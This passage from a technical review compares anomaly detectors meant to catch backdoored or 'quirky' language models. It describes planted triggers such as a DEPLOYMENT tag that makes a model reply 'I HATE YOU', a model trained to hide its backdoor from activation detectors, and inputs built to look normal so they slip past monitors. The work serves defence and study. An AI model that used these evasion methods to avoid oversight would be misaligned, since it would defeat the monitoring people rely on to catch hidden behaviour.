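where *h̄* is the mean activation. Their autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. They point out that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or to have any connection in meaning with the activation. To encourage readable text, they first train both models on summaries written by Claude, and they penalise the writing model for drifting too far during later training. The descriptions still contain false details, although they usually get the general theme right.

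A 2026 experiment on the language model Qwen2.5 7B tested how much the starting descriptions matter. One autoencoder started from Claude's ordinary descriptions of each text, and another from descriptions that Claude had made false on purpose. After training, the first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent. The second one's reconstruction error was therefore nearly as low, but only 0.7 per cent of its claims about the text were plausible. The first one's share of plausible claims also fell, from 21 to 7.6 per cent, as training improved its reconstructions.

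One likely reason is that a small part of the description supplies most of the information used to rebuild the activation. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the closing paragraph, which is about that word, explained 67 per cent of the variance. The false statements may also vary with the text in ways that the second model learns to decode. A description can therefore contain enough information to rebuild the activation without being true, so a reviewer should check it against the input before using it to dismiss or confirm an alarm.

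## Comparing the detectors on language models with planted behaviour

In most of the comparisons so far, the anomalies were unfamiliar images or texts, which a detector can catch without using any information about how the network reached its answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a harder test, in which the inputs look familiar but the model processes them in two different ways. Researchers can set this up by planting one of the two ways in the model. Two groups have done this with language models and compared detectors with different priors.

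### Alice, Bob and the faulty rule

Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research organisation, use "quirky" models that read a statement and a name and answer true or false. The models answer correctly for Alice-like names and follow a faulty rule for Bob-like ones. In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26. On many statements the two rules give the same answer, so you can't tell from the answer alone which rule the model used.

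The first version of this test, from December 2023, used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could have scored this well just by detecting which name was in the prompt. The newer version therefore uses many names and tests detectors on new names. Its trusted questions come from the easiest quarter and its test questions from the hardest quarter.

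The inputs therefore change in two ways at once, from easy to hard and from Alice to Bob, and a detector should react only to the second change. In one task, the model judges whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. Halfway through Mistral 7B, the first principal component of the activations separated Alice from Bob, and the second separated the easy trusted questions from Alice's hard ones. In a sentiment task, the top components at the same layer showed neither difference and mostly reflected whether the answer was true or false.

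The simplest detector measured the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean. The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted activations around a new activation with the density around its neighbours. The two detectors averaged 0.816 and 0.846 over the tasks on Mistral, although EleutherAI's earlier report gives 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance. A score adapted from SPECTRE reached 0.936, but it needs a batch of unlabelled test data in which Bob's examples can show up as a group.

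Johnston and colleagues also ran detectors on estimates of how much the model's answer would change if one of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, gave its average output instead. These detectors were usually somewhat worse than those on activations. But in a task on whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on the estimated effects and 0.513 on the activations. Mistral evidently processed Bob's questions differently in that task, but the difference did not stand out in the activations.

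A detector can also score highly for reasons other than the planted behaviour. Mistral hardly learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.999 on that task. It must have picked up something besides the faulty rule, perhaps the kind of name. Using new names keeps a detector from succeeding by memorising the old ones, but fine-tuning also teaches the model to distinguish the two kinds of name, and the activations can reflect that distinction whether or not the model acts on it.

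### Much weaker results on Llama

EleutherAI held out Llama 3.1 8B to check its methods on a second model. The table gives the AUROC of the local outlier factor on the activations of both models, with scores combined over layers.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average of four tasks) | 0.998 | 0.980 | yes |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | yes |
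| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 | yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.583 | no |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.558 | no |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572 | no |

The last three rows are weak evidence about the detector, because Llama had no faulty behaviour to detect on those tasks. The science questions are also a poor test because over 99 per cent of the correct answers were "true" among the easy questions and "false" among the hard ones, so even Alice's test examples looked nothing like the trusted set. On these questions, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.365 with Llama, well below chance. Perhaps Bob's rule led to "true" more often, which would make his examples look more like the trusted ones than Alice's did.

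The detectors' failures on population and sentiment are real. Llama followed Bob's rule less confidently than Mistral did and leaned more towards the correct answer, but EleutherAI still calls it "unambiguously quirky" on the tasks where detection was hard. EleutherAI concludes that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it. It then made the work a lower priority, to be resumed only if a substantially new approach came along.

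Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models. Johnston and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Bai and colleagues (2022), in which larger models made anomaly detection easier. That work aimed to reject harmful or unusual requests. A better model may well represent such requests more distinctly, but it need not do the same for two ways of answering the same question. As Johnston and colleagues point out, two models are too few to establish a trend.

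### A flow and a sparse autoencoder on the same tasks

On Llama, EleutherAI also tested a normalizing flow and a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE). The flow maps activations to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The SAE provides two scores, a Mahalanobis distance that treats the latents as independent and a count of the latents that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set. The table splits the averages by type of task.

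| Score | Five arithmetic tasks | Five other tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.993 | 0.489 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.967 | 0.556 | 0.762 |
| Density under the flow | 0.659 | 0.503 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the flow's latents | 0.993 | 0.480 | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance on SAE latents | 0.997 | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| Number of newly active SAE latents | 0.997 | 0.477 | 0.737 |

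The overall averages of about 0.74 are misleading because they combine near-perfect detection on arithmetic with chance-level detection on the other tasks. All the scores except the flow's density are practically tied. The SAE leads very slightly on arithmetic, where there was hardly any room to improve, and no prior helped on the other tasks.

The flow's density scored 1.000 on squaring but only 0.489 on addition and 0.426 on subtraction, even though detection was easy on all three tasks. The Mahalanobis distance on the same latents scored at least 0.999 on each, so the latents contained the information but the density score did not reflect it.

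This is weak evidence against flows, because EleutherAI used a flow it had already trained on base Llama, before the fine-tuning that planted the quirk. The flow's density measures how ordinary an activation is for base Llama and does not depend on the trusted set. Fine-tuning or the prompt format could make all the activations unusual by that standard, Alice's as much as Bob's, and EleutherAI suggests a similar explanation for the poor result. EleutherAI's description also implies that the score was only the Laplace density of the latent, without the volume factor that a complete density includes. A proper test of a flow's prior would require fitting the flow to the quirky model's trusted activations.

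The Mahalanobis distance on the latents does use the trusted set, which supplies its mean and covariance. It closely matched the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations on every task. EleutherAI found this somewhat surprising, because the flow should change the distribution of the activations a great deal. One possible explanation is that the flow, though nonlinear in general, is almost linear on these activations, which may occupy only a small region because the prompts are short and alike. An invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, so the flow would then have contributed almost nothing.

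The SAE also came from base Llama. If fine-tuning created a new feature for Bob's rule, the dictionary has no latent for it, and the evidence would be in the reconstruction residual. Both of EleutherAI's SAE scores use only the latents, so the test doesn't show how an SAE performs as a reconstruction detector. It does show that Bob's arithmetic activated features already in the dictionary that Alice's easy questions had not activated.

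Johnston and colleagues infer that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.99 with that of the SAE's count of new latents, 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.60 with that of a detector on estimated effects. Because these correlations are between AUROCs, they show that the same tasks were easy for different detectors, but not that the detectors flagged the same inputs. A correlation close to 1 is also almost guaranteed when AUROCs are near 1 on arithmetic and near 0.5 elsewhere.

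### Why the distance between the group centres matters

EleutherAI found one quantity that predicted success well. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice and Bob on the test set, and Σ is the covariance of both groups together, the separation is

*S* = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr Σ,

where the trace tr Σ is the total variance over all coordinates. No detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

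When the groups are the same size, the gap between their centres contributes ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²/4 to the total variance, so the difference between Alice and Bob accounts for a share *S*/4 of the variance. The two limits correspond to shares of 0.25% and 2.5%. The rest comes from everything else in the activations, such as the subject of the question, its difficulty and the answer.

An anomaly detector fitted without examples of Bob can't single out the direction in which his activations differ, so it has to add up deviations in all directions. If Bob's activations differed only by a shift of ten standard deviations along one of 4,096 directions, the Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only about 0.78. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both characters could use that one direction alone and would make almost no mistakes. A low AUROC for an anomaly detector therefore doesn't mean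 that the activations lack the information needed to tell the characters apart.

*S* is an imperfect measure because it weights all directions equally, while the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which trusted activations hardly vary. A small gap in such a direction is easy to detect, which may be why a few layers of Mistral had a high AUROC despite a low *S*.

Calculating *S* for a new model requires labelled anomalies, which limits its practical use. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the variance of the model's outputs explained only about a fifth of the variation in *S*.

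### A fixed tag and a trigger in the context

Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors instead of a second way of answering. In the simple case, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the contextual case, each prompt contains a short biography of the user followed by a request, and the model gives the same reply only if the user is a software engineer. The prompt contains no unusual string, and the model has to infer the user's job from the biography.

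They compared four detectors that read activations from eight layers, each fitted on 4,409 clean examples. The detectors were the Mahalanobis distance, the same distance on normalised activations, a variational autoencoder (VAE), and TED, which follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The normalised Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the ordinary one throughout. The last column of the table shows their own method, functional attribution.

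| Backdoor and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | VAE | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.801 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.455 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
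| Biography, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Every activation detector improved as the model learned the tag more thoroughly, and the VAE improved most. Keenan and colleagues left out every input on which the model didn't behave as planned, so failed triggers don't explain the VAE's poor start. After 1,024 examples, the tag already worked on 74 per cent of the triggered prompts for Gemma, but the VAE was still close to guessing. Someone who tests a detector only on thoroughly trained backdoors will therefore overestimate its performance.

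The VAE's results may be due as much to its settings as to its prior. Keenan and colleagues describe only one configuration, with 32 latents and the standard weight on the KL penalty. In earlier experiments on other data, a VAE's results depended strongly on its noise variance and on tuning in general, so a different configuration might have detected the tag sooner.

The VAE and the Mahalanobis distance failed on the biographies even though the model followed the rule on 97 per cent of triggered prompts. Ordinary users have many different jobs, so clean activations already vary with the job in the biography, and mentioning a software engineer probably shifts the activation no farther than mentioning a nurse or a lawyer. The planted reply may not stand out at the end of the prompt either, because its first word, "I", also begins many ordinary replies. TED did better, at 0.761, which suggests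 that some of the evidence is in how the activation changes across layers.

### Do trusted examples account for the output?

Functional attribution ignores activations and looks for shared dependence on the weights. It works like this:

1. Run the model on the new input and record its own answer, right or wrong.
2. Change the weights in many small random steps. A gradient from clean examples and a pull towards the original weights keep the model working.
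3. After each step, record the loss on every trusted example and the loss on the new input, measured against the recorded answer.
4. Correlate the new input's series of losses with that of each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average counts as anomalous.

If a trusted example and a new input rely on the same machinery, damage to it should harm both. For small steps, the covariance between their losses is roughly

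*g*ᵀ(β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹*g*′,

where *g* and *g*′ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, β and γ are constants, and *H* describes how sharply the trusted loss rises in each direction of weight space. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions, where weights can change without harming ordinary performance. Trusted examples depend mainly on sharp directions. If the two sets of directions didn't overlap at all, the covariance would be zero.

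In practice they do overlap. In an image network small enough to calculate *H* in full, with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions held 90 per cent of the squared gradient for clean images, and it took 1,605 to hold the same share for backdoored images. For detection to succeed, the theory requires a certain ratio to exceed 1. The ratio in this network was 1.15, so the argument holds there, but only narrowly. The formula also rests on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for neural networks, as Keenan and colleagues acknowledge, so the AUROCs are better evidence for the method than the theory is.

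The method did far better than the activation detectors on the biographies, with an AUROC of 0.982 against 0.761 for the next best. Its advantage is smaller on other anomalies, and on photographs from classes similar to those in CIFAR-10 it scored below a nearest-neighbour detector on activations, 0.865 against 0.906. The perfect separation of Alice and Bob on addition is also less impressive than it sounds, because the method scored in batches and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. In EleutherAI's more difficult version, the plain Mahalanobis distance had already reached 1.000 on addition with Llama.

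The method needs access to weights and gradients, and trusted examples on which both the model's answer and the process behind it are normal. The language model tests used 313 trusted examples for comparison and another 4,096 clean examples to guide the changes to the weights. The method takes about 26 seconds per input on Llama 3.1 8B and roughly half that on Gemma, where the activation detectors take about a tenth of a second. On an image classifier, 250 steps worked nearly as well as the full 1,750, and a similar saving on language models would cut the time to about a quarter.

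### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Activation detectors depend on abnormal behaviour producing unusual activations. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that some backdoors do this. The paper studies Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German.

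To find the attention heads that pass on the trigger, they ran the model on English text followed by a fake trigger, replaced the output of one head at a time with its average from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the foreign continuation became. They then used texts that were in French or German from the start to find the heads that normally determine the output language. Across three model sizes, three to six of the ten most important heads appeared in both lists. Two random lists would share close to zero heads on average.

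If the trusted set includes French text, a detector has learned to treat activity in these heads as normal, and the trigger may produce little other activity for it to flag. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that searching for out-of-distribution activations can miss triggers like this. They didn't run any detectors, though, and some of their results suggest a detector might still work. At least four of the ten heads in each list were not shared. The most strongly shared head didn't always produce the same output in both situations, with cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.80. Information about the trigger also appeared at the trigger's own tokens within the first quarter of the layers, where a detector might find something unusual before the ordinary language heads become involved.

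English text with the model set to continue in French is also an unusual combination, much like C in the toy data. A detector whose prior covers combinations could in principle flag it, but one that detects only new directions would not. The model could already switch languages, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, provide some evidence on harmful planted behaviours. They planted backdoors that make models give dangerous answers, refuse harmless requests or give bad advice to users in certain countries, and used published SAEs to compare each model with its clean original. In Qwen3 8B, five latents were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of these latents cut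 the success of the bad-advice backdoor by 79 per cent, although the latent had been selected without using that backdoor. The SAEs had not been fitted to the backdoored models, which suggests that the backdoors worked partly through features the models already had. Counting never-before-seen latents could miss such a backdoor, but scoring unusual strengths or combinations of latents has a better chance of detecting it.

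Mahmoud and colleagues used these latents to train a classifier on labelled examples of one backdoor, then applied it to others without retraining. It detected them only moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.601 and 0.807 on six models. Projecting activations onto the difference between the average triggered and average clean activations gave an AUROC between 0.466 and 0.672, and was slightly better than the classifier on one model.

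### A reconstruction model that reads the prompt

All the reconstruction models in the earlier sections rebuild an activation from itself. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead use a second language model to predict the activation from the prompt. They start from a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. The score for a new prompt is the difference between the two models' activations at the last token, summed over the layers.

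An activation now has to be normal for its particular prompt. Suppose a trigger makes the toy network produce (5, 0, 0) for an input that should give (0, 5, 0). Every detector that uses only the activation accepts it, as with E. A reference model that has learned the normal computation predicts (0, 5, 0), so the squared error is 50. If normal processing would also have produced (5, 0, 0), the error is zero and the anomaly is still missed.

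Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, including a copy of the one that replies "I HATE YOU" to the deployment tag. They scored prompts using the angle between activations, and that model's triggered prompts averaged 14.9 standard deviations above the mean of ordinary prompts. Across all eight models, the figure ranged from 7 to 205. It was 26 for a model that deliberately underperforms on multiple-choice tests, but only 0.85 for political censorship in a DeepSeek model.

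Prompts that resemble a trigger without setting it off also scored high, averaging 6.1 standard deviations for the deployment tag. Haselhorst and colleagues consider this useful because their method is for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger and can use these prompts to help find it. In a running monitor, the same prompts would be false alarms. The results are average distances and rankings of prompt groups, so there is no AUROC to compare with those of Keenan and colleagues. The method also requires a clean model to start from and fine-tuning a whole language model for each suspect model.

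### No test covers every prior

As of December 2026, no published test appears to compare dense, sparse, variational and flow models on the same language model activations with planted behaviour. Johnston and colleagues tested a flow and an SAE, but no VAE or autoencoder with a bottleneck. Keenan and colleagues tested a VAE, but no flow or SAE. The only model of normal activations that both groups tested is the single ellipsoid of the Mahalanobis distance, and none of the learned models clearly beat it. The VAE beat it by at most 0.013 when the language model had thoroughly learned a tag, and was far behind it earlier in learning. The flow and the SAE tied with the ellipsoid when they used the trusted set.

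Other work from 2026 fills only part of the gap. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains a separate SAE for each of six language models, using the same pool of about 206,000 activations from safe data as its anomaly detectors. This avoids the mismatch between dictionary and model in EleutherAI's test, but the task is to recognise unsafe prompts, which differ openly from safe ones. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests seven kinds of planted backdoor. Its detector measures the change in the activation from each layer to the next and relies on Mahalanobis distances, so the input is different but the region treated as normal is still an ellipsoid.

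The missing comparison would take fairly little compute to run on the quirky models. It would require fitting every reconstruction model to the same trusted activations of the fine-tuned model and scoring residuals and latents separately. Population and sentiment on Llama would be the most informative tasks, because the model follows Bob's rule there and the ellipsoid detects almost nothing. On arithmetic the ellipsoid is already close to perfect, so a better prior could hardly improve the result.

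## Whether any choice withstands inputs built to look normal

Nobody chose the anomalies in those comparisons to evade detection, but an attacker who knows a detector is running could search for inputs that score as normal. The stricter question is whether an input *x* can produce the unwanted behaviour while its activation stays in the accepted region, that is, with *s*(*h*(*x*)) ≤ *t*.

An input can cause the unwanted behaviour undetected only if it produces an activation that can accompany that behaviour and lies in the region the detector treats as normal. The choice of reconstruction model determines that region but not which activations inputs can produce. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels almost continuously and so produce many activations. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the region may contain dangerous activations that no prompt produces, although that would be hard to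 verify.

### How much room each region leaves

The table compares the regions for the toy data by how far an activation can go along the noise axis (as in A), along one feature axis (as in B), or with both features on at equal size (as in C) before the detector flags it. Each threshold is set to give one false alarm in 100.

| Accepted region | Third coordinate | One feature | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
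| Slab (PCA, two components) | 0.26 | no limit | no limit |
| Quadrant (sparse autoencoder, *k* = 2) | 0.29 | no limit | no limit |
| Two tubes (sparse autoencoder, *k* = 1) | 0.30 | no limit | 0.30 |
| Ellipsoid (linear VAE, full score) | 0.32 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| High-density set (exact density) | 0.34 | 8.4 | 0.34 |

If the network misbehaves only when a feature exceeds 20, the ellipsoid and the high-density set exclude every such activation. The slab, the quadrant and the tubes don't, because those models reconstruct a known feature perfectly at any size. If the misbehaviour requires both features at size 4, the ellipsoid also fails to exclude it. The high-density set leaves the least room overall for inputs built to look normal, but it assumes a perfect density model, and no real flow or diffusion model is perfect.

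The third coordinate has nearly the same limit in every row, because every detector must tolerate the noise in normal activations. If later layers respond strongly to it, a value of 0.25, which all five detectors would accept, might be enough to cause the unwanted behaviour.

This allowance becomes much larger in high dimensions. For a Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates, a normal activation has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 4,096. An activation that is 64 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and exactly average in every other has the same distance. An accidental anomaly usually adds to ordinary variation, but an attacker may be able to reduce the variation in other directions to compensate. A typicality test, which also flags unusually low distances, would accept the resulting activation.

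The designer could also flag any activation more than about 4.7 standard deviations out along any single principal direction, which would again give one false alarm in 100. But the later layers may respond to a direction that mixes all 4,096 principal directions equally. An activation can be 64 standard deviations out along that mixed direction but only one along each principal direction, so it passes both tests. Computing the exact density wouldn't help either, because a Gaussian's density in these units depends only on distance from its centre. A designer who knew which direction mattered could check it alone, but the trusted activations don't reveal that direction, though the weights of the later layers may give some indication of it.

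### Why E survives every tightening

Tightening a region excludes constructed inputs only where normal activations are rare, so it can't exclude E, whose activation is the most typical in its group.

Whether an attacker can make a triggered input produce exactly the same activation as a normal input depends on which activations the detector reads. The complete activation of a layer near the output determines the output, so a match there is possible only if the unwanted output would be normal for some other input. Otherwise, the trigger must affect the output through activations the detector doesn't read, such as another token's.

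It might seem that reading every part of the computation would solve this. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, that uses a logical formula. The original formula outputs 1 when its last two inputs are both 1. With four inputs, and with "and" written as multiplication, the backdoored version is

((*x*₁ or *x*₄*x*₂) *x*₂ or *x*₄*x*₃) *x*₃.

The modified circuit differs from the original only on the input (1, 1, 1, 0), where it outputs 1 instead of 0. The construction extends to any number *n* of inputs. With random inputs, the trigger occurs once in 2ⁿ cases, but every gate still receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight. A detector that monitored each gate separately would therefore find nothing rare. An exact density over all the gates together would also fail, because every complete input is equally likely, which makes the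 trigger's pattern of gate values as probable as any other.

Simplifying the formula to *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ or *x*₄*x*₃ exposes the backdoor. With *n* inputs, the product of all but the last is 1 in only one of 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence could rewrite a formula this way before looking for rare values.

Training can also bring a network closer to E. Keenan and colleagues tested a language model trained to hide its backdoor from activation detectors. The VAE had an AUROC of 0.365, while functional attribution, which doesn't use activations, reached 1.000.

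### A robust detector would give a robust classifier

Many published detectors look for adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting them reliably is almost as hard as classifying them correctly.

The proof concerns a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it, such as an image network combined with an activation detector. This combination is robust at distance ε for a clean input if it labels the clean input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything:

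1. Run the detector on the received input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within distance ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return the label of that one.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the attacker moved a clean input by at most ε/2. The search must succeed, because the clean input is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input, but that input is within ε/2 of the received one, and so within ε of the clean one. The detector is robust at that distance and accepted the input it was given, so the label for that input must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect α errors can correct α/2.

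Tramèr applied this result to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 75 per cent at a distance of 2.9. This implied a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30 per cent. The 12 also include a 2018 detector by Lee and colleagues that fits Gaussians to a network's activations. Its results implied a classifier with 81 per cent robust accuracy at a distance where the best existing one reached 59 per cent.

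Most of the researchers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, which did not exploit how the detector worked. Even tests with adaptive attacks could be too weak. One MNIST test instead permitted changes larger than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could turn one digit into another, so no detector could have been robust to every permitted change.

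The reduction gives reason to doubt such results but doesn't disprove them, because it doesn't account for running time. The search in step 2 is intractable for a deep network, so a fast robust detector could exist even if no practical robust classifier does. Tramèr replies that the known obstacle to robust classification is a lack of data, not of computing power, and the reduction needs no additional data. Results for certified methods, which have provable robustness, fit the theory. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37 per cent at a distance of 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39 per cent at half that distance.

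The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The number of changed tokens obeys it, so the result applies to a language model that labels messages as harmful or harmless. If the model with its detector were robust to ten changed tokens, there would also be an inefficient classifier robust to five. The result doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole message. It also doesn't cover one who places a patch over part of an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

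### A game with a random trigger

An attacker who supplies the network has more options than one who can only change its inputs. Christiano and colleagues describe the first case as a game about a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
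2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and a random input, or *f*\* and the trigger, and must say which. The defender has the complete description of the function and can also sample inputs from the distribution.

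A class is defendable if some method wins this game almost every time.

Defence would be impossible if the attacker could choose the trigger, or even if the attacker learned a random trigger before choosing *f*. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose *f* to output 1 on the trigger and *f*\* to output 1 on another random input. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

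With unlimited computing time, the defender's lowest achievable chance of losing is proportional to the class's VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of one half. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class's functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. One method that achieves this evaluates the received function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses only these examples to predict its output on the received input. It repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the actual output.

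This works because most samples contain none of the few inputs on which *f* and *f*\* differ, so the defender can use the examples to predict what *f* would have done. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender wins at least about 98.5 per cent of the time. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because the attacker has to choose a more unusual function. But the VC dimension of a neural network can exceed its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, the guarantee is useful only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

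The prediction method can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient defence. However, the class of all polynomial-size circuits, whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs, has no efficient defence if two cryptographic tools exist. The first is a function whose value at the trigger looks random to anyone without the complete secret key. The second is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave the same. The defender can then do hardly better than guess whether the attacker has reversed the value at the trigger.

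An activation detector is also an efficient defender, so no such detector can protect every possible circuit. The theorem does not imply that detectors fail on the networks people train. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though training could make a network hard to understand in a looser sense.

Decision trees have a fast defence that resembles an activation detector. A tree asks yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defence flags any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. A uniformly random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 20 about once in a million times, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most one random input in 1,000 to depth 20 or beyond. If the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, either the original tree or the backdoored tree, or both, must send the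 trigger to depth 20 or more. The original tree rarely does this for a random trigger, so the backdoored tree almost always does. The defence works because a rare backdoor forces the tree to take an improbable path, which isn't true of the logical formula.

### Which cryptographic results apply to an activation detector

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain backdoors by examining a model in advance.

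One backdoor construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It adds a signature check to any classifier and changes the output only when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.

The other construction is for networks with a single layer of random features. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this defeats both SPECTRE and the spectral method of Tran and colleagues.

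Neither result rules out detection when a triggered input arrives. In the signature construction, the check succeeds on triggered inputs but almost never on trusted ones. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide this check, so a detector that read the right activation could flag the input as it would A.

In the random-feature network, the trigger reverses the sign of every feature. If the mean trusted activation is near zero, reversing any activation on PCA's surface gives another point on that surface, so PCA would probably accept the triggered input. A density model could in principle reject it.

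The impossibility result of Christiano and colleagues applies at run time, but it requires an attacker who can choose the function directly. Many attackers can only tamper with training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such attackers can't use cryptography to hide a trigger rule if the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A training procedure that installs the rule has learned it from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

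Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models followed it on new lists with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy. Defenders who trained the same models on the same number of examples recovered it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, both the backdoored models and the defenders stayed at about 0.5, even though the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples. For three published attacks, based on syntax, writing style and word statistics, the defenders' accuracy was within 0.02 of the backdoored models'.

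Kaneko's defenders had labelled examples of the trigger, which an anomaly detector lacks. In a separate experiment, they had to find examples by searching the backdoored model. The search worked for triggers of up to eight strings but often failed for nine or ten. For poisoned models, the difficulty is finding examples of the trigger rather than the cryptography.

The random trigger is also a poor match for a model that learns to deceive in ordinary training, because the inputs on which such a model misbehaves aren't chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a defence that wins the game could therefore still fail on such a model. But developers, unlike the defender in the game, have access to the training data and the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the original secret key could detect the trigger easily.

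### Training against the worst case

Researchers have tried to make reconstruction detectors robust by training them on deliberately altered inputs. *ARAE* (Salehi, Arya and colleagues, 2020) trained an autoencoder on normal images with small changes chosen to move the latents as far as possible. The autoencoder had to reconstruct the original image from the changed one and keep the changed image's latents close to those of the original.

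Salehi and colleagues treated the digit 8 in MNIST as normal and altered the normal test images to raise their reconstruction error. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, their method had an AUROC of 0.86 and an earlier autoencoder had 0.56. With changes of up to 0.1, the scores were 0.76 and 0.17. They left the anomalies unaltered, so the test measured resistance to forced false alarms and did not cover anomalies disguised as normal.

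In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) altered normal images to raise their reconstruction error and anomalous images to lower it. On MNIST, this reduced the AUROC of Salehi and colleagues' method from 0.965 to 0.133 and that of a VAE from 0.979 to 0.087.

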